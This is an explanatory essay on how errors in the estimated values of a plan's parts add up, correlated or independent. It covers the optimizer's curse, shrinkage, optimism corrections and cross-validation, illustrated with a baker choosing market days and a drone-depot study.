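# Correlated and independent errors in plan values that are added up from parts

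## How errors in the parts of a plan add up

Planners often estimate the value of a plan by splitting it into parts, estimating the value of each part, and adding up the estimates. People make household budgets and project schedules this way, and many computer programs that search for good plans use the same method. It is convenient because small, familiar things are easier to estimate than large, unfamiliar ones. But every estimate is somewhat wrong, and the total includes all of these errors. How far off the total is depends heavily on whether the errors have a common cause.

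A baker plans to sell bread on 25 weekend market days this season. She estimates the profit for each day, such as £300 for one and £450 for another, and the 25 estimates add up to £9,000. Each market day is a *component* of the plan, meaning a part with its own value estimate. The *plan value* is the sum of the components' true values, and the *estimated plan value* is £9,000.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, take a "true value" to be the expected value that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. For example, a $50,000 consulting study might estimate a quantity whose true value would cost millions to work out. The true value of a market day, such as a Saturday in June, is therefore an average over everything that could happen that day, including rain, and the actual takings vary around that average. A *component error* is a component's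 estimated value minus its true value. A wet summer would lower the takings on all 25 days without any component error, provided that the baker's estimates had used the correct probability of rain.

Some of her errors are *independent*, meaning that knowing one doesn't help her predict another. For example, she misremembers last year's takings at one market and misjudges the size of the crowd at another. If all 25 estimates also use the same flour price and that price is too low, every estimate is too high. The part of the component errors that comes from this one source is a *shared error*. If she took the price from an old list and would use that list again when redoing her sums, the shared error would keep its sign and size each time, making it a *shared bias*. A source that affects only one class of components, such as the seaside markets, produces a *group error*. The *correlation* between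 two component errors, written ρ (rho), measures how strongly they move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for errors that are identical up to scale.

### The error of a plan fixed in advance

Suppose the council has allotted the baker the 25 days, so she has no choice to make and only wants to know what they will earn. Let the plan have m components, and let each component's error have a mean of zero and a spread of σ. The spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let every pair of component errors have correlation ρ.

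The error of the total is the sum of the m component errors. Squaring that sum gives m² products. In m of them an error multiplies itself, and these average σ². In the other m(m − 1) an error multiplies a different error, and these average ρσ². A user called Clarinetist set out this count on a statistics forum, in answer to a question titled *calculating the variance of the average of b dependent random variable*. Adding up the two kinds of product gives

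variance of the total error = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With σ = 1, which might stand for £100 per market day, the formula gives these figures:

| Components (m) | Spread of total, ρ = 0 | Spread of total, ρ = 0.2 | Spread per component, ρ = 0 | Spread per component, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
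| 100 | 10.0 | 45.6 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 448.1 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

If the errors are independent, the baker's total is typically off by about £500, because most of the overestimates and underestimates cancel. If all 25 estimates missed by £100 in the same direction, the total would be off by £2,500. A correlation of 0.2 between the errors raises the typical error from £500 to about £1,200. With 100 components, the same correlation makes the typical error more than four times as large as it would be with independent errors.

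The last two columns show the total's spread divided by m, which is σ√[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero. If ρ is zero, the error per component also falls towards zero. If ρ is positive, the error per component levels off at σ√ρ, about 0.45 in the table.

Each component error can be treated as the sum of a shared piece, which is the same for all components and has variance ρσ², and a private piece with variance (1 − ρ)σ². When m components are added up, the spread of the shared part of the total grows in proportion to m, while the spread of the private part grows only with the square root of m. For 100 components and ρ = 0.2, the shared part has a spread of 44.7σ and the private part 8.9σ. The shared piece therefore causes nearly all of the error in the total, although it supplies only a fifth of the variance in any single component.

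Even very weak correlations between errors matter when a plan has many parts. If 100 components each have an error with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is 14.1, compared with 10 if the errors were uncorrelated. The variance nearly doubles because the 9,900 products of different errors together add 99 to the 100 contributed by the squared errors. A planner comparing pairs of errors would need a great deal of data to detect a correlation this small.

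A set of m errors with correlation ρ averages out only as well as m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent errors would. For 100 components at ρ = 0.2, that number is fewer than five, and it never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is five, however large m becomes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the related problem of combining dependent sources and found that a set of them is worth no more than a smaller number of independent ones.

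JCGM (2008), the guide to measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, describes ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each, wired in series to make 10,000 ohms. A technician has calibrated all ten against one standard resistor, which is itself uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and the comparisons add almost no error. Treating the ten errors as independent would give an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the chain. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values by the same amount in the same direction.

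The guide also gives a practical way to remove this kind of correlation, which is to list the common influence as a separate input with its own uncertainty. In its example, one thermometer supplies corrections to two quantities, and the correlation between them disappears once the thermometer's calibration is a separate input. The baker could do the same with the price of flour. The error would remain, but she would see all of it in one place instead of a small part in each of 25 estimates.

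Errors can also be negatively correlated. If the baker knows quite well how many loaves the district buys in a season, but not how the sales divide between towns, then overestimating sales in one town means underestimating them in another, and the total is more accurate than it would be if the errors were independent. But the variance of a sum cannot be negative, so if every pair of m errors has the same correlation, that correlation can be as high as 1 but no lower than −1/(m − 1), which is about −0.04 for 25 components.

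### Totals that are wrong on average

The results so far assume that errors average zero. If every estimate also has a constant bias b, the total of m estimates has a bias of m times b. A bias of 0.2 per component is small compared with a spread of 1, and the baker would never notice £20 in a single market day. Over 25 days, the bias adds up to £500, which equals the spread from independent errors. Over 100 components, the total bias is twice the spread that independent errors would produce over the same number.

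Whether a mistake counts as correlation or as bias depends on which repetitions are considered. If many bakers each use a different price list, some too high and some too low, the component errors average zero across the group and are correlated. If one baker keeps redoing her estimates with the same list, the mistake in the list stays the same, so for her it is a bias. Averaging her repeated estimates therefore reduces the independent errors but not the shared one, which she can detect only by using a different source or checking against actual results.

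A total can also be wrong when every component estimate is correct. Suppose two neighbouring towns hold markets on the same weekend, and the baker would earn £400 at either one if she went to it alone. If she goes to both, she earns £700, because some of Sunday's customers already have her bread at home. Adding the two separate values gives £800. The true value of the plan is the sum of the separate values plus a correction for interactions between the components, here minus £100, which the planner has left out. This is not estimation error as defined above, since each component's estimate equals its value.

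Studying each market more carefully on its own reduces the component errors, but it does not account for customers who will not buy twice. To find that interaction, the baker has to look at combinations of markets. Interactions can also add value. If two markets can share the hire of one van, the sum of their separate values is lower than what they are worth together.

Ignored interactions that mostly run in one direction can act as a shared bias, since they push the total the same way every time the planner adds up the parts. They can also grow faster than a constant bias in each component, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of components. There are 300 pairs among 25 components and 4,950 among 100, so a loss of £2 on every pair adds up to £600 in the first case and £9,900 in the second. If each component interacts with only a few neighbours, as is probably true of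 markets, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of components, m, as it would with a constant bias.

### Choosing the plan that looks best

The council's allotment left the baker nothing to decide, but planners more often choose the plan with the highest estimated value from many possible plans. Here, *selection* means choosing a plan this way, and *optimism* means a plan's estimated value minus its true value. If a plan is fixed in advance and the estimates are unbiased, its average optimism is zero however the component errors are correlated, but this no longer holds under selection.

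Smith and Winkler introduced the problem with a small example of three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst's estimates of them are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate. Since every option is worth zero and the highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. Suppose the baker compares three equally good seasons with no market in common, and the error in each total has a standard deviation of £500. She should expect the season she picks to earn about £425 less than its estimate. The average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It keeps rising as options are added, but more and more slowly.

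When an analyst chooses the option with the highest of several noisy estimates, that estimate is too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse*. An unbiased estimate is right on average across all the times it could be made, including those when it comes out low. But the analyst acts on it only when it is higher than the others, and a positive error makes that more likely.

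*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that if estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate has an average optimism of at least zero, where optimism is the estimate minus the true value. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the truly best option's, so its optimism is at least its estimate minus the best option's true value. Because the chosen option has the highest estimate, that difference is at least the best option's own estimation error. This error averages zero when estimates are unbiased, so the average optimism cannot be negative. The proof does not assume normal distributions or independent errors.

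The size of the optimism depends on how far apart the options' true values are. It is largest when the options are equally good, because only error can then decide the choice. When Smith and Winkler moved the three true values apart, the analyst picked the best option more often and the optimism shrank. A mistake in the simulation made it shrink too fast in their published figures. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the paper puts the average optimism at 0.54, rather than the original 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At two standard deviations the corrected figure is 0.21, even though the analyst then picks the best option 92 per cent of the time. Ben-Haim reprints the uncorrected figures.

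A correlation that makes the value of a fixed plan less certain can make the comparison between plans less prone to the optimizer's curse, if the plans share the same errors. Different schemes for developing one oil field, for example, may all rest on the same guess at how much oil is in the ground, and a wrong guess raises or lowers all their estimates together. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options, each estimated too high or too low by a fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the analyst picks it. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen estimate is not too high on average.

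J. Richard Harrison and James March argued in 1984, before the idea had its current name, that choosing by unbiased but imperfect estimates leads to disappointment on average. Smith and Winkler took the term "postdecision surprise" from their paper, *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, in that the contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its cost.

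The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that picking the highest estimate may still lead to perfectly good decisions, and that the mistake is taking that estimate at face value. In the three-option example, no other rule would have done better, since all the options were worth the same.

A disappointing result is therefore weak evidence that anybody's estimates were slanted. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) build models to measure how much disappointment comes from systematic bias in the estimates (due to wishful thinking or deliberate misrepresentation, for example) and how much from the bias that selection creates by itself. A planner who knows of a constant systematic bias can subtract it from every estimate. For the bias from selection, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which in its simplest form is *shrinkage*: the planner moves each estimate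 towards a prior mean, the value she would have expected before studying that option, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is. If the noise and the true values have the same variance, each estimate moves halfway. Ben-Haim accepts that this removes the bias from selection but asks where the planner would get the probability distributions it requires.

In Smith and Winkler's examples, the analyst chooses once among whole options, but a plan made of parts can involve a choice at every part. Gelman describes a decision tree in which the planner picks whichever of two actions looks better in each of many situations, then averages over the situations to value the tree. The resulting value is systematically too high because every choice biases it upward. When a plan's value is a sum, this bias accumulates with the number of parts.

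## Choosing among many parts whose errors are independent

Suppose the council now lets the baker pick one of ten towns for each of her 25 market days. Every town would earn her £300 on any day, so every possible plan is worth £7,500. She doesn't know this, and her estimates for each town and day have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ = £100. For each day, she picks the town with the highest estimate.

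The highest of ten standard normal errors averages 1.54, with a spread of 0.59. She therefore values the town she picks for a given day at about £454 on average. She underestimates it only if all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in 1,024 slots. Over the season, her total overestimate averages 25 × 1.54 = 38.5σ, with a spread of √25 × 0.59 = 2.9σ. She expects to earn about £11,350, which is too high by about £3,850, give or take £290. If the council had fixed the plan, her error would have averaged zero, with a spread of £500.

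| Slots (m) | Fixed plan: spread of error | Chosen plan: average optimism | Chosen plan: spread of optimism | Average ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 153.9 | 5.9 | 26.2 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 1,538.8 | 18.6 | 82.9 |

In a fixed plan, positive and negative errors cancel, and the remaining error grows with the square root of m. In the chosen plan, each slot adds an average overestimate of 1.54, so the total overestimate grows in proportion to m. Only the deviations from 1.54 cancel, so adding parts makes the overestimate more certain. If the baker attached the fixed plan's margin of £500 to her chosen total, the shortfall would be 7.7 times that margin.

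If the baker had picked the best of ten complete seasons with no market in common, the average optimism would have been 1.54 × £500, or about £770. Choosing a town for each day separately means choosing among 10²⁵ seasons, and the average optimism is five times as large. The number of slots matters more than the number of candidates in each slot. Tripling the slots triples the optimism, while tripling the candidates from 10 to 30 raises it by about a third, because the highest of 30 errors averages about two standard deviations, a figure that *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* also gives.

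If the candidates in each slot differed in value, the optimism would be smaller but would still grow in proportion to the number of slots, m. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, three options whose true values are three standard deviations apart produce an average optimism of 0.07. With 25 such slots, the total optimism is under 2, well below the random spread of about 5, but it exceeds the random spread above about 200 slots.

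### One hundred components to include or leave out

The baker's choices made no difference to her earnings, but choices do matter in an example from *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021). A planner can include or leave out each of 100 components. Fourteen of them add 1 to the plan's value and 86 subtract 1, so the best possible plan is worth 14. The planner averages three measurements of each component, each with a variance of 2, so each estimate has a variance of 2/3 and a standard deviation of s = 0.816. She includes every component with a positive estimate.

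Over a million simulations, the chosen plan looked worth 18.36 on average, which is more than the perfect plan, and was actually worth 2.97. The normal distribution gives almost the same figures without simulation. Write μ for a component's true value, Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and φ for its density. The planner includes the component with probability Φ(μ/s). On average it contributes

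- μΦ(μ/s) to the plan's true value, and
- μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s) to its estimated value.

Since 1/s is 1.22, she includes a good component with probability 0.890 and a bad one with probability 0.110. The extra term sφ(μ/s) is 0.816 × 0.188 = 0.154 for both, because the normal density is symmetric.

| | 14 good components | 86 bad components | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number included | 12.46 | 9.49 | 21.94 |
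| Estimated value | 14.61 | 3.74 | 18.35 |
| True value | 12.46 | −9.49 | 2.97 |
| Optimism | 2.15 | 13.23 | 15.39 |

Each of the 100 components, good or bad, adds 0.154 of optimism on average. A good component usually gets into the plan, and its estimate is then only 0.17 too high on average. A bad component rarely gets in, because it does so only when its error is large and positive, and its estimate is then 1.39 too high on average. It looks worth about +0.39 when it is actually worth −1. Most components are bad, so bad components account for 13.2 of the total optimism of 15.4. That total has a spread of about 4.8. With 100 times as many components, it would average about 1,539 with a spread of only 48.

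Gupta and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Small-Data, Large-Scale Linear Optimization with Uncertain Objectives*, call this setting the small-data, large-scale regime, in which the planner has many uncertain quantities and little information about each. It can arise even in very large datasets. Gupta (2021), in *Optimization in the Small-Data, Large-Scale Regime*, cites a collection of 25 million film ratings in which 60 per cent of the 62,000 films have ten ratings or fewer. At one large online retailer, half of the products had fewer than ten sales in the previous quarter, even in the most popular categories.

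### Shrinking each estimate

Shrinkage corrects the estimates before the planner adds them up. Suppose the baker's towns do differ, and their true values have a normal distribution with a mean of £300 and a spread of τ = £100. Her errors still have a spread of σ = £100. If she estimates one town at £500, its shrunk value is

prior mean + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − prior mean) = 300 + ½ × 200 = £400.

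More towns have true values near £300 than near £500, so an estimate of £500 is more often too high than too low. The towns she would estimate at £500 have an average true value of £400.

With ten such towns to choose from, the highest estimate averages £518, but the town it belongs to is worth £409 on average. Over 25 days, the raw estimates add up to about £12,940, while the shrunk estimates and her actual earnings each total £10,220 on average. She picks the same towns either way, because all her estimates are equally noisy and shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. She still earns £2,720 more than she would by picking towns at random, which is half the gain she would expect from the raw estimates.

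*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out the result that the expected disappointment disappears if the prior matches the distribution the true values come from, the planner knows how noisy her estimates are, and she uses the shrunk values both to choose and to value the plan. A shrunk value is the average true value of all options that would give the same data. Since the planner chooses by looking only at those data, her choice cannot make that average wrong. In the first example, where every town was worth £300, the correct prior has no spread, so she would shrink every estimate to exactly £300.

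For the 100 components, the correct prior is a 14 per cent chance of +1 and an 86 per cent chance of −1. If one component has an estimate of +0.4, its chance of being worth +1 rises from 14 to 35 per cent, so its average value is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. A planner using this prior would leave it out, even though its raw estimate is positive. She would include only components with estimates above about 0.61, and her plan would be worth far more than one based on raw estimates.

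A prior with the wrong shape can improve the plan and still misstate its value. Suppose the planner uses a normal prior with the correct mean of −0.72 and the correct variance of 0.48. Her plan is worth more than twice as much as the one from raw estimates, but she now undervalues it:

| Values used to choose and add up | Estimated plan value | True plan value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 18.35 | 2.97 |
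| Estimates shrunk with a normal prior | 1.99 | 6.40 |
| Estimates adjusted with the correct prior | 7.48 | 7.48 |

Ben-Haim asked where a planner would get the prior. When there are many components, their estimates together contain information about it. The 100 estimates average about −0.72, with a variance of about 1.15. Subtracting the known noise variance of 0.67 leaves a variance of 0.48 for the true values. Gupta and Kallus (2019), in *Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization*, prove a related result for many separate decision problems. As the number of problems grows, their method learns how much to shrink, even if each problem has only a small, fixed amount of data.

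When some estimates are much noisier than others, shrinkage can also change how the candidates rank. Gupta describes a problem in which half the candidates are worth 0 and have estimates with a spread of 10, while the other half are worth 1 and have estimates with a spread of 1. The planner must choose the best one per cent. If she ranks candidates by their raw estimates, nearly all her choices are worthless candidates with estimates above 20.5. Her plan then captures almost none of the achievable value, while choosing at random would capture half. With a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior variance of 0.25, a noisy estimate of 20.5 shrinks to 0.55, but a precise estimate of 2 shrinks only to 0.80 and so ranks higher.

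Even the best adjustment cannot replace the missing data. Gupta reports a theorem that, for any decision rule, there is a problem with components worth +1 or −1 and a noise variance of 1 in which the rule earns less than 84.2 per cent of what a fully informed planner would.

### Estimating the optimism and subtracting it

A planner can also leave her estimates alone, work out how much optimism her search has produced, and subtract it from the total. Gupta and colleagues do this with their *Variance Gradient Correction*, which estimates the optimism from how fast the highest total rises as the estimates become noisier. In the baker's first example, all the towns are equally good, so scaling up every error by 1 per cent raises the highest total by 1 per cent of the optimism, or 0.385. Multiplying that rise by 100 gives the full optimism of 38.5.

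The same reasoning works when the components differ in value. If every error grows by a very small fraction λ, the choice of plan hardly changes, so the plan's estimated value rises by λ times the sum of the errors of the components already in it. That sum is the optimism, so it equals the rise divided by λ.

The planner cannot see her errors, so she stretches them indirectly by adding random noise. If an estimate has error variance σ², adding independent noise with variance (2λ + λ²)σ² gives it the same distribution as multiplying its error by 1 + λ. She adds this noise to one component at a time, finds the best plan again, and averages the rise in its total over many random draws. She then sums the average rises for all the components and divides by λ.

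With 100 components and λ = 0.01, the highest total rises on average from 18.35 to 18.51. Dividing this rise of 0.155 by λ gives an estimated optimism of 15.5, close to the true 15.39. Gupta and colleagues' own calculation gave an average estimate of 2.95 for the plan's value, close to the true value of 2.97.

A smaller λ makes the correction less biased but more variable from one dataset to the next. The method requires the planner to know how noisy each estimate is, and it works best when the errors are roughly normal and a change in one estimate alters only a small part of the plan. Some problems split into many small ones once the planner has fixed a few decisions. For these, Gupta and colleagues prove that the error of the corrected value becomes small relative to the number of components as that number grows, even if data on each component remain scarce.

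Gupta also explains an earlier correction, which uses Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions. The planner shifts each estimate up and down by a small amount h and counts how many components enter or leave the plan. With h = 0.1, on average about 4.6 of the 100 estimates lie close enough to zero for this to happen. Multiplying this count by the noise variance and dividing by 2h gives 4.6 × 0.667/0.2, or about 15.4, which is again the right answer. But the correction jumps by 3.3 whenever the count changes by one. The Variance Gradient Correction changes smoothly, and Gupta and colleagues credit this for its lower error in their experiments.

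Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2005), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, consider two remedies for optimism in trees with a choice in each of many situations. One is hierarchical Bayes, which shrinks estimates with a prior learned from the data. The other is the parametric bootstrap. In its simplest form, the planner treats her estimates as the true values, adds fresh noise to them, searches again and records how far the chosen plan's noisy value exceeds its original estimate.

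This simple bootstrap would put the optimism for the 100 components at 15.8 on average, which is close to the true value, but for the baker's equally good towns it would give only 27.2 instead of 38.5. Her errors already make identical towns look different, and the bootstrap treats those differences as real, so fewer of the choices depend on the fresh noise.

### Why holding back data can mislead

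A more familiar check is to test a plan on data that was not used to choose it. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the planner sets aside one of her three measurements of each component, chooses a plan using the other two, and values that plan using the measurements she set aside. She repeats this for each of the three measurements and averages the results. The errors in the measurements she set aside did not influence the choice, so this valuation is not optimistic.

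But cross-validation estimates the value of a plan chosen with two measurements, while the planner will use one chosen with all three. With only two, the variance of each estimate rises from 2/3 to 1. The chance of including a good component falls to 0.841 and the chance of including a bad one rises to 0.159, so the plan's average value is 14 × 0.841 − 86 × 0.159 = −1.87. In Gupta and colleagues' simulations, cross-validation gave −1.86, which is almost exactly right for that plan. The planner would wrongly conclude that she should include nothing, and would give up a plan worth 2.97.

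Adding components does not solve this problem. In a similar example from Gupta, the planner has two measurements of each component and holds one back. The plan she would choose using both measurements is worth 0.061 per component, but its value estimated from the held-back measurements is −0.019 per component. As the number of components grows, she becomes practically certain to reject it.

Cross-validation works much better when the candidate plans don't depend on the noisy estimates. For example, a planner might compare a few fixed formulas for predicting travel times from road length and speed limit. Holding back data leaves each formula's plan unchanged, and Gupta proves that cross-validation then finds a nearly best one. But splitting the data cannot reveal a shared bias, because both parts contain it.

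### Sending drones to cardiac arrests

Gupta and colleagues compared the methods on a problem from emergency medicine. A drone can carry a defibrillator to somebody in cardiac arrest and may arrive before the ambulance. The planner chooses sites for drone depots from 31 police, fire and paramedic stations in and around Ontario, and then decides which locations each depot should serve. The value of the plan is the total time it saves compared with sending only ambulances.

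The researchers used eight years of cardiac arrest records to simulate between 50 and 3,200 events. They treated one set of time savings as the true values and added normally distributed noise to produce the planner's estimates. As the number of events grew, the bias of the Variance Gradient Correction shrank towards zero, while cross-validation that held back half the data remained biased.

They then used each method to pick from a family of dispatch rules that mix the noisy estimates with a simple policy of sending a drone anywhere within a set flying time. The rule picked with the Variance Gradient Correction saved 1.43 per cent more time overall than the one picked with cross-validation. It did less than 1 per cent worse for patients within 600 seconds of a depot, and saved 13.8 per cent more time for those farther away. The cross-validated rule sent drones to more places that the ambulance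 would reach first.

Cross-validation can hold back much less than half the data. In a test with 100 samples behind each estimate, the researchers divided the data into between 2 and 100 parts and held back one part at a time. The Variance Gradient Correction had a lower error than cross-validation in every case. When the researchers used the methods to pick a rule, cross-validation came closest with 20 parts, but a planner would not have known in advance to choose 20.

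The simulated noise was normal and of known size, which suits the correction, but real forecasts might suit it less well. The study predicted ambulance times from past trips to nearby locations, so forecasts for two neighbouring streets would rely on many of the same trips and probably share some of their errors.

### When one error changes the effect of another

In the baker's 25 slots and in the 100-component example, each choice depends only on its own estimates. Many plans have constraints that link the choices, such as a budget or a requirement that a route be continuous. An error in one component can then change what the planner chooses for the others, even if all the errors are independent.

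Smet, in *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods*, measured this effect in three problems. In each, a simulated classifier sometimes put components in the wrong category, for example by giving a job the wrong priority. Smet looked at *regret*, the true value lost by planning with the wrong categories instead of the correct ones. Unlike optimism, regret compares the true values of two plans. Smet calculated the average regret with all the errors present, then estimated it more simply by adding up the regret each error would cause alone, weighted by how often that error occurs.

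For scheduling 100 to 300 jobs on one machine, the simple sum was typically within 0.5 per cent of the full result. A job with the wrong priority moves forwards or backwards in the queue, and most of the harm comes from the jobs it passes. The sum was less accurate for the knapsack problem, in which the planner fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. There it was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Wrongly including one item can push out another, and which one depends on the other estimates.

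The third problem was to find the fastest route through a road network with 2,626 junctions and 5,773 road segments. The sum was consistently too high, and when the classifier was least accurate it could be more than 100 per cent too high. Suppose two errors would each send a driver on the same ten-minute detour. If both occur, the driver loses only ten minutes, but adding their separate effects gives twenty. A route's travel time is exactly the sum of its segments' times, but the harm from errors in those times does not add up this way.

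Optimism can also grow more slowly than the value of the plan. *The Optimizer's Windfall* (Bei and Wu, 2026) studies problems whose value comes from pairs or larger groups of components. One example is to divide the three corners of a triangle into two groups so that as many sides as possible run between the groups. The best division has two such sides. Suppose a planner keeps each corner with probability one half, solves the smaller problem that remains, and scales up the answer. The scaled-up value of any fixed division is right on average, but that of the best division of the remaining corners averages 2.5 instead of 2.

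Bei and Wu prove that, for problems with n components in which most pairs interact, this excess as a share of n² is at most a constant divided by the square root of the average number of components kept. The relative overestimate therefore shrinks as the sample grows. The baker's stays the same however many market days she adds, because each day brings ten new errors to choose among. In Bei and Wu's problem, n random draws affect roughly n² pairs, so there is much less randomness per unit of value.

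## The same choice when the parts share a source of error

The baker's errors have been independent so far, but she probably uses some of the same information in many of her estimates. Suppose she still picks one of ten pitches for each of 25 market days, and every pitch is still worth £300. Her error for a pitch can now have three layers:

error = common error + group error + own error.

The common error, which a wrong flour price could cause, is the same for every candidate on every day. The group error is the same for all candidates in one group, such as the pitches of one supplier whose brochure exaggerates the crowds. The own error affects a single candidate. These three layers of error are independent and average zero, and their variances add up to σ², with σ = £100 as before. The errors of two pitches from different suppliers have a correlation equal to the common layer's share of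 the total variance. For two pitches from the same supplier, the correlation is the sum of the common and group shares.

### Errors common to every candidate

Suppose a fifth of the error variance is shared by all the pitches and the rest is specific to each pitch, so that ρ = 0.2. When the baker compares ten pitches for a Saturday in June, the shared error raises or lowers all ten estimates equally, so it doesn't affect her choice. The pitch-specific errors still do, and their standard deviation is √0.8 × £100, or about £89. Her average overestimate for the season therefore falls from 38.5σ to 38.5σ × √0.8 = 34.4σ, or about £3,440.

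In *Structure, Not Belief*, Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala (2026) prove a general version of this result. They study an algorithm that adds random noise to its estimates so that it tries different options, but the same mathematics applies to errors. If all the errors have the same spread and every pair has correlation ρ, picking the highest estimates gives, on average, exactly the same choices as it would with independent errors multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

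The common error has a spread of √0.2 × £100, or £45, for each pitch. Because it is the same in all 25 pitches, it still adds a spread 25 times as large, about £1,120, to the season's total. Together with what remains of the pitches' own errors, this gives the optimism a spread of 11.5σ.

| Correlation from the common layer | Fixed plan: spread of error | Chosen plan: average optimism | Chosen plan: spread of optimism |
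|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 12.0 | 34.4 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 18.0 | 27.2 | 17.8 |
| 0.8 | 22.5 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 |

As the correlation rises, the baker overestimates her chosen plan by less on average, but the error in any one case becomes harder to predict. At a correlation of 1, she ranks the pitches perfectly, but her total is as uncertain as if the council had chosen for her.

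The common error cancels completely only if it affects every candidate by the same amount. Suppose she sells 400 loaves at a busy market and 200 at a quiet one, and she underestimates the price of flour, so each loaf looks 10p cheaper to bake than it is. She overestimates the busy market by £40 and the quiet one by £20. The £20 they share cancels, but the other £20 favours busy markets, just as a group error would.

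A shared error can also change the choice when the planner decides how many parts to include. Suppose the baker can trade on as many of 42 days as she likes. After she subtracts what she would earn by staying in her shop, the days' true values run from £205 down to −£205 in steps of £10. If her estimates were correct, she would trade on the 21 days with positive values and gain £2,205.

If every estimate is £50 too high, she adds five days that lose money. Her plan now has 26 days and is worth £2,080, but she expects £3,380. If every estimate is £50 too low, she drops five profitable days. Her 16-day plan is also worth £2,080, but she expects only £1,280. She overestimates by £1,300 in the first case and underestimates by £800 in the second, so if the two errors are equally likely, she overestimates by £250 on average. The average is above zero because the positive error lengthens the plan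 and is therefore counted 26 times, while the negative error is counted only 16 times.

### Ten suppliers for 25 days

Suppose instead that ten suppliers each offer the baker one pitch on every market day, and that she misjudges all of a supplier's pitches by the same amount, perhaps because she judged each supplier from a single brochure. The supplier she overestimates most looks best every day, so she picks it all 25 times.

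Her average optimism is still 38.5σ, because she still chooses among ten independent errors each day and the average of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are correlated. But she has drawn only ten errors in total, instead of the original 250. The spread of her optimism is therefore 25 × 0.59 = 14.7σ, compared with 2.9σ when every pitch had its own error. She would overestimate her earnings by more than about £5,770 in one season out of ten, and by less than about £2,050 in another one out of ten.

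With independent errors, the spread of the optimism per day falls from 0.59σ for one market day to 0.12σ for 25 days and 0.06σ for 100. With supplier errors, it stays at 0.59σ however long the season is. To reduce it, the baker would need more information about the suppliers, which planning more days doesn't provide.

A plan can concentrate on an overestimated group even when only part of the error is at group level. Suppose the baker overestimates one supplier by £150 on every pitch and has no group error for the other nine, while each pitch also has its own error with a spread of £100. The overestimated supplier then has the highest estimate about 51 per cent of the time, so the baker gives it about 13 of her 25 days. It is no better than the others and would get 2.5 days on average if she chose at random.

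Limiting the days per supplier reduces this effect. If all the error is at supplier level and no supplier can have more than five days, she uses the five suppliers that look best, and her average optimism falls from £3,850 to about £1,850. Here the limit costs her nothing, because every supplier is equally good. If the suppliers' true values also had a spread of £100, the limit would cost her about £1,400 of real earnings over the season.

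### Accepting or rejecting each component

Correlation between the errors doesn't change a plan's average optimism when the planner compares each component with a fixed standard instead of with other candidates. In the example of 100 components from Gupta and colleagues, the planner includes every component with a positive estimate. A component contributes its error to the optimism if she includes it and nothing if she doesn't, so its average contribution depends only on its own true value and the distribution of its own error. The 100 averages add up to 15.4, whatever the correlation. The plan's average true value also stays at 2.97, for the same reason.

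The spread of the optimism does depend on the correlation. It is 4.8 when the errors are independent, 15.8 when every pair has a correlation of 0.2, and 45.6 when all 100 components have the same error. In that last case there are only three possible plans:

| Size of the single error | Probability | Components included | Average estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above +1 | 11% | All 100 | 67.5 | −72 |
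| Between −1 and +1 | 78% | The 14 good ones | 14 | 14 |
| Below −1 | 11% | None | 0 | 0 |

The planner finds the perfect plan more than three times in four, but about once in nine attempts she accepts everything and expects a large gain from a plan that loses 72. With independent errors, she would nearly always get a mediocre plan. The averages are the same in both cases, so a planner who will choose only once needs to know the correlation as well as the average.

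### Making the estimates again

A careful baker might check her chosen plan by making the 25 estimates again. This works well if each of her errors was specific to one pitch, because the new errors are independent of the ones that influenced her choice, and the new total averages the correct £7,500. But if she judged the suppliers from brochures and rereads the same brochures, she gets £11,350 again.

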